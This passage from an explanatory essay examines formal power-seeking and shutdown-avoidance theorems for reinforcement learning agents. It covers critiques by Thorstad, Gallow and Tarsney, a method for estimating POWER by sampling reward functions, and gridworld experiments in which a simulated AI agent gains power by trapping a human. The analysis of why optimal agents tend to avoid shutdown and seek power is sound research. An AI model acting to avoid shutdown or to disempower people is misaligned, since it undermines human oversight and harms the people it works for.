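The proof doesn't require an exact copy. Suppose the agent can be sure of reaching a state, such as a charging dock, and returning to it repeatedly. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits, with a visit on the next step counting as 1. If V is greater than 1 and shutting down is strictly best, shutdown must have a higher reward than the dock. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher reward V times by carrying on, while shutting down earns the lower reward once, so it carries on. If n states qualify,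 the goals that favour carrying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1.

Corridors, loops and chance are much less of an obstacle here than in the original theorems. At γ = 0.9, a dock where the agent can stay qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. At γ = 0.99, a chase that repeats every forty moves contains forty qualifying states if it begins immediately, even though no relabelling could match it with a game-over screen. Random delays matter only through their effect on V.

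The proof has this flexibility because it assumes that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once and that no reward is negative. After the first step, being off is therefore worth 0, and no other state can be worth less. In earlier sections, the agent received the shutdown reward at every step. Under that convention, shutdown's visit count would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, and no other state could have a higher one.

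In the environment with a two-state passage between the agent and a room, the reward functions with a single −1 made the "most" statement false under the old convention at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every reward makes these functions nonnegative and doesn't change what is optimal, as long as the agent keeps receiving the shutdown reward forever. But if it receives that reward only once, carrying on is better than shutting down for all six of the shifted functions at γ = 0.9, because carrying on is worth at least 8.1 and shutting down at most 0.9.

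It is reasonable to assume that shutdown gives a reward only once if training episodes end at shutdown, since the agent then receives nothing afterwards. The assumption that rewards are nonnegative is harder to justify, because many tasks give the agent a small negative reward for every step, and an agent that expects only negative rewards does best by ending the episode.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and they ask for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold. Thorstad's objection applies again here, because a system that has learned what people generally want won't treat "shutdown is worth 1 and the dock 0" and its reverse as equally good guesses just because both fit the training data. The theorem also does not cover an agent that practised shutting down in training if the new situation leads to the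 same shutdown state. It is most relevant to an agent with no experience of shutdown and no basis for generalising to it.

### Assumptions about goals alone

Copies are also unnecessary if we assume that goals are symmetric, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be valued. The published theorems don't cover the earlier choice between risking immediate death and picking any of a thousand rooms, but if the rewards are independent uniform draws, the risky action is optimal with a probability of only about five in a million. This result comes entirely from the assumption about rewards, so it doesn't apply to a designer who cares about one particular room.

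In work on "instrumental divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that three constraints on what one may assume about an agent's desires leave few convergent goals, and that showing problematic power-seeking takes more substantive assumptions about the agent. According to Thorstad, Gallow does find that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping options open. But disempowering humanity might close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep some options open is also weaker than a tendency to keep as many open as possible.

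The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal, and concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that there is something importantly right about it. But Tarsney argues that results resting on substantial assumptions about either goals or the environment can give the idea only limited support. This criticism applies both to results that assume an exact copy and to those that assume independent uniform rewards. Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. In many situations the options are unranked, so convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The earlier choice between a permanent loop of two states and one of three is probably such a case, since some orbits favour each loop and uniform rewards favour neither.

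Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The symmetry condition is also easiest to meet in these cases. If one action would let an agent bring about any outcome that the alternatives allow, without any delay, the options it leaves open already include all of theirs, so no relabelling is needed.

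## Measuring the tendency by sampling reward functions

A modeller can estimate an action's optimality probability even when an environment fails the symmetry condition. The modeller draws thousands of reward functions at random, solves the environment for each one by computer, and calculates the share of draws in which the action is optimal. The same solutions give an estimate of POWER. This method doesn't require relabelling states, so it also works in environments with random transitions or irregular layouts.

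### The procedure

1. Fix the list of states, the discount rate and a distribution over reward functions.
2. Draw a reward function and compute the optimal value of every state. Value iteration does this by starting from a guess and repeatedly replacing each state's value with its reward plus γ times the best expected value one step ahead.
3. At the choice in question, record which action is best and by how much it leads.
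4. For each state of interest, record the normalised optimal value that POWER averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of wins estimates optimality probability, and the average of the records from step 4 estimates POWER.

If an action is optimal with probability p, the estimate of p from n sampled reward functions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives the resulting 95% margins and the highest plausible probability for an action that was not optimal under any sampled reward function.

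| Draws | Margin for a probability near 1/2 | Upper limit after no wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.001 | 0.000003 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does each POWER record, so its margin is never wider than the one in the middle column. The last column matters for shutdown because reward functions that favour it may be very rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million favours immediate death in Pac-Man, and 10,000 draws are too few to distinguish that rate from one in ten thousand.

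The solver also introduces error. Each round of value iteration multiplies this error by γ, so reducing it to a millionth of its initial size takes 6 rounds at γ = 0.1 and about 1,400 at γ = 0.99. If the values may be off by up to η, the modeller should count as undecided any draw in which the best action leads the next best by less than 2η.

Cases with known answers are a good first test of the code. In the eight-state environment with independent uniform rewards, going left, going right and shutting down each have probability 1/3 as γ approaches 0, because only the next state's reward matters. As γ approaches 1, the probabilities approach 0.29, 0.47 and 0.24. The robot with unreliable steering can be used to check that the code handles noise. Driving on should be optimal with probability 2/3 − δ/3. Turner and colleagues published code for small deterministic environments, so a noisy one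 needs a different solver.

### Why one number is not enough

Turner and colleagues use the environment from the first section to prove their Proposition B.1, that seeking more POWER doesn't imply being more likely to be optimal. In that environment, the action leading to POWER 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the action leading to POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

An environment laid out like a small building produces the same numbers. The agent starts outside and can enter a waiting room or a hall. It can stay in the waiting room forever or move to the hall. From the hall it must enter one of two bedrooms, where it stays permanently.

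At γ = 1 with independent uniform rewards, the waiting room has POWER 3/4, because the agent there can still settle in the best of three places, and the hall has POWER 2/3. But entering the waiting room is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the three. Otherwise the agent does better to go straight to the hall and reach its favourite bedroom a step sooner. At lower discount rates, entering the waiting room is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6, and its POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12, while the hall's is still 2/3. So at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the waiting room has more POWER, but going straight to the hall is more likely to be optimal.

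Turner and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a mean and a median. For a very patient agent, the waiting room is better in a third of the draws, by an average of 1/4 per step forever. The hall is better in the other two thirds, but it saves only one step. POWER reflects the size of these gains, whereas optimality probability reflects only how often each option is better. A modeller who measured POWER alone would wrongly expect most agents to enter the waiting room, while optimality probability alone would not show how large the waiting room's advantage can be. Recording the leads in step 3 shows both how often each option is better and by how much.

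The 1/3 is the limit as γ approaches 1. If the solver maximizes only the long-run average reward, the delay has no effect on it, and entering the waiting room is optimal under every reward function. A report of the results should therefore state which criterion the solver used.

A comparison of two states' POWER is more precise if it uses the same sampled reward functions for both. With 10,000 samples, this reduces the standard error of the difference here from 0.0031 to 0.0016.

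### Choices that drive the answer

Sampling more reward functions doesn't correct a bad choice in step 1. Splitting "off" into six states raised the probability of powering down from 0.25 to 0.67 in the robot's house. In the environment with the extra corridor, the ranking by POWER reversed at γ ≈ 0.618.

The reward distribution can matter even more. Christian Tarsney constructs an example in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* in which an agent chooses between two ways of influencing a lottery. It can strike out one outcome and receive one of the rest at random, or it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes:

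| Utilities | Strike one out | Boost one | Probability that striking out is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 11/12 | 1 |
| One outcome 1, the rest 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Independent uniform draws | varies | varies | 0.11 |

None of these distributions favours any outcome over another, but the tendency never appears under some and always appears under others. According to Tarsney, an agent that is easy to please benefits mainly from avoiding the few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please benefits mainly from a better chance of the few good ones. A modeller who samples only uniform rewards has therefore tested only one kind of agent. Adding a run in which nearly every state is good and another in which nearly every state is bad would take little extra work.

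### POWER in gridworlds

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), a series of forum posts, measured POWER this way in gridworlds, where an agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. It drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then used value iteration to find the optimal policy for each sampled reward function.

Harris reports that, with a single agent on a three-by-three grid, POWER was higher in cells close to many others, such as the centre. In a maze of 31 cells at γ = 0.01, it was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. This ordering matches the limit as γ approaches 0, where an agent with k possible next cells has POWER k/(k + 1), which is 4/5 at a three-way junction, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. A 220-cell grid with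 an irregular layout gave the same pattern.

None of these differences needed an exact copy. From any starting cell in such a grid, every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a shortest route to some cell, and some reward function makes that route strictly best. An involution that matched all these routes would have to send neighbours to neighbours everywhere, so it would be a symmetry of the whole grid. Such a symmetry can map one corner of a square grid to another, but never a corner to the centre. For γ below 1, Proposition 6.6 can therefore prove only ties here, yet the centre had measurably more POWER than the corners.

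For patient agents, the differences in POWER are smaller than they look on the coloured maps. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells are within 0.01 of each other. The animation over discount rates rescales its colours in every frame, so the concentration it shows is relative to the other cells in that frame.

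Optimal agents also don't necessarily settle in the middle, even though POWER is higher there. A very patient agent goes to whichever of the 31 cells has the highest reward, so it leaves any given cell, central or not, with probability 30/31. These experiments measured POWER and had no shutdown state, so they support only half of what the theorems claim. In the comments, Harris proposed two further experiments. One adds a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns and can't leave. The other plots POWER along an agent's route, to see whether it rises towards the junctions and then falls as the agent heads for its goal.

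### A human and an AI in the maze

Harris and Suo then put two agents in the maze, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The first represents a human and learns its optimal policies while the second moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policies and train the second agent, which represents a powerful AI, against them. The two agents' rewards are independent. The human's POWER is what its frozen policies earn once the AI has adapted, so it is no longer an average of optimal values.

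At γ = 0.1, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, with the human in the same place in both cases. Across all joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54. Harris and Suo call such agents instrumentally misaligned by default, because states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other even though their goals were unrelated. On the three-by-three grid, the correlation in POWER stayed negative until the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

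Much of this comes from how the model assigns rewards. Each joint state has its own reward, so the human's reward depends on where the AI stands, even though the two can pass through each other. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other's reward, and the correlation would be exactly zero.

The joint rewards also explain the size of the effect. The human can't predict the AI's next move, so the value of each human move is an average over the cells the AI might enter. Averages over more cells vary less, so the human gains less by choosing the best move. For a human that looks one step ahead and has four cells to choose from, POWER is about 0.67 if the AI has three possible next cells and 0.65 if it has four, close to the measured values. The human loses POWER here because the AI is harder to predict, so I would hesitate to call the effect competition.

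The runs in which the agents could not share a cell are better evidence of conflict, because one agent could now block the other.

| Discount rate | Correlation when they can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

At γ = 0.1, both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other, so both had a reason to keep apart, and the correlation became less negative. The ban reversed the earlier comparison, and the human had POWER 0.640 with the AI beside it in the corridor and 0.651 with the AI at the junction. At γ = 0.99, the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

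*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a newer measure that doesn't assume optimal play. It starts from a person's probability of achieving each of many possible goals, given a forecast of how everyone will behave, and combines these probabilities into a single value in bits. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever one of eight goals they choose has 3 bits. The measure excludes single terminal states as goals, partly because including them would make it respond poorly when a modeller refines the world model. It suits noisy environments with several agents, but it doesn't count how often an action is optimal, so it can't replace step 3.

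### Orbits and size

An estimate from independent, identically distributed rewards averages over orbits, so it can be high even when the tendency fails in some of them. With 99 docks and a 1% steering failure, sampling would give the correct probability, 0.985, that driving on is optimal. But it would almost certainly draw no reward function close to the orbit in which 99 of 100 reward functions favour switching off. Where it applies, the theorem for several copies gives a bound that holds for every orbit.

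A modeller can examine a single orbit by fixing a list of rewards and shuffling it among the states. Lists of only 0s and 1s are good to test first, because most of the counterexamples in earlier sections came from them. In a small environment, the modeller can try every arrangement of such a list. But even if every orbit tested shows the tendency, infinitely many remain untested.

Sampling also requires solving the environment again for every draw. This is manageable with 961 joint states, but the same maze with five agents has more than 28 million, and a robot that controls forty on/off switches has about a trillion possible settings. For environments that large, the modeller has to replace the exact solver with a planner or a trained network.

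Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually find for each reward function. In their example, going left leads to a choice of two terminal states. Going right leads to a choice of three, but reaching two of them requires one particular action each, out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, an optimal agent has POWER 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions still has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right. This version of POWER is probably more useful for predicting a real system, but its ranking of the two sides can be the opposite of the one the theorems give.
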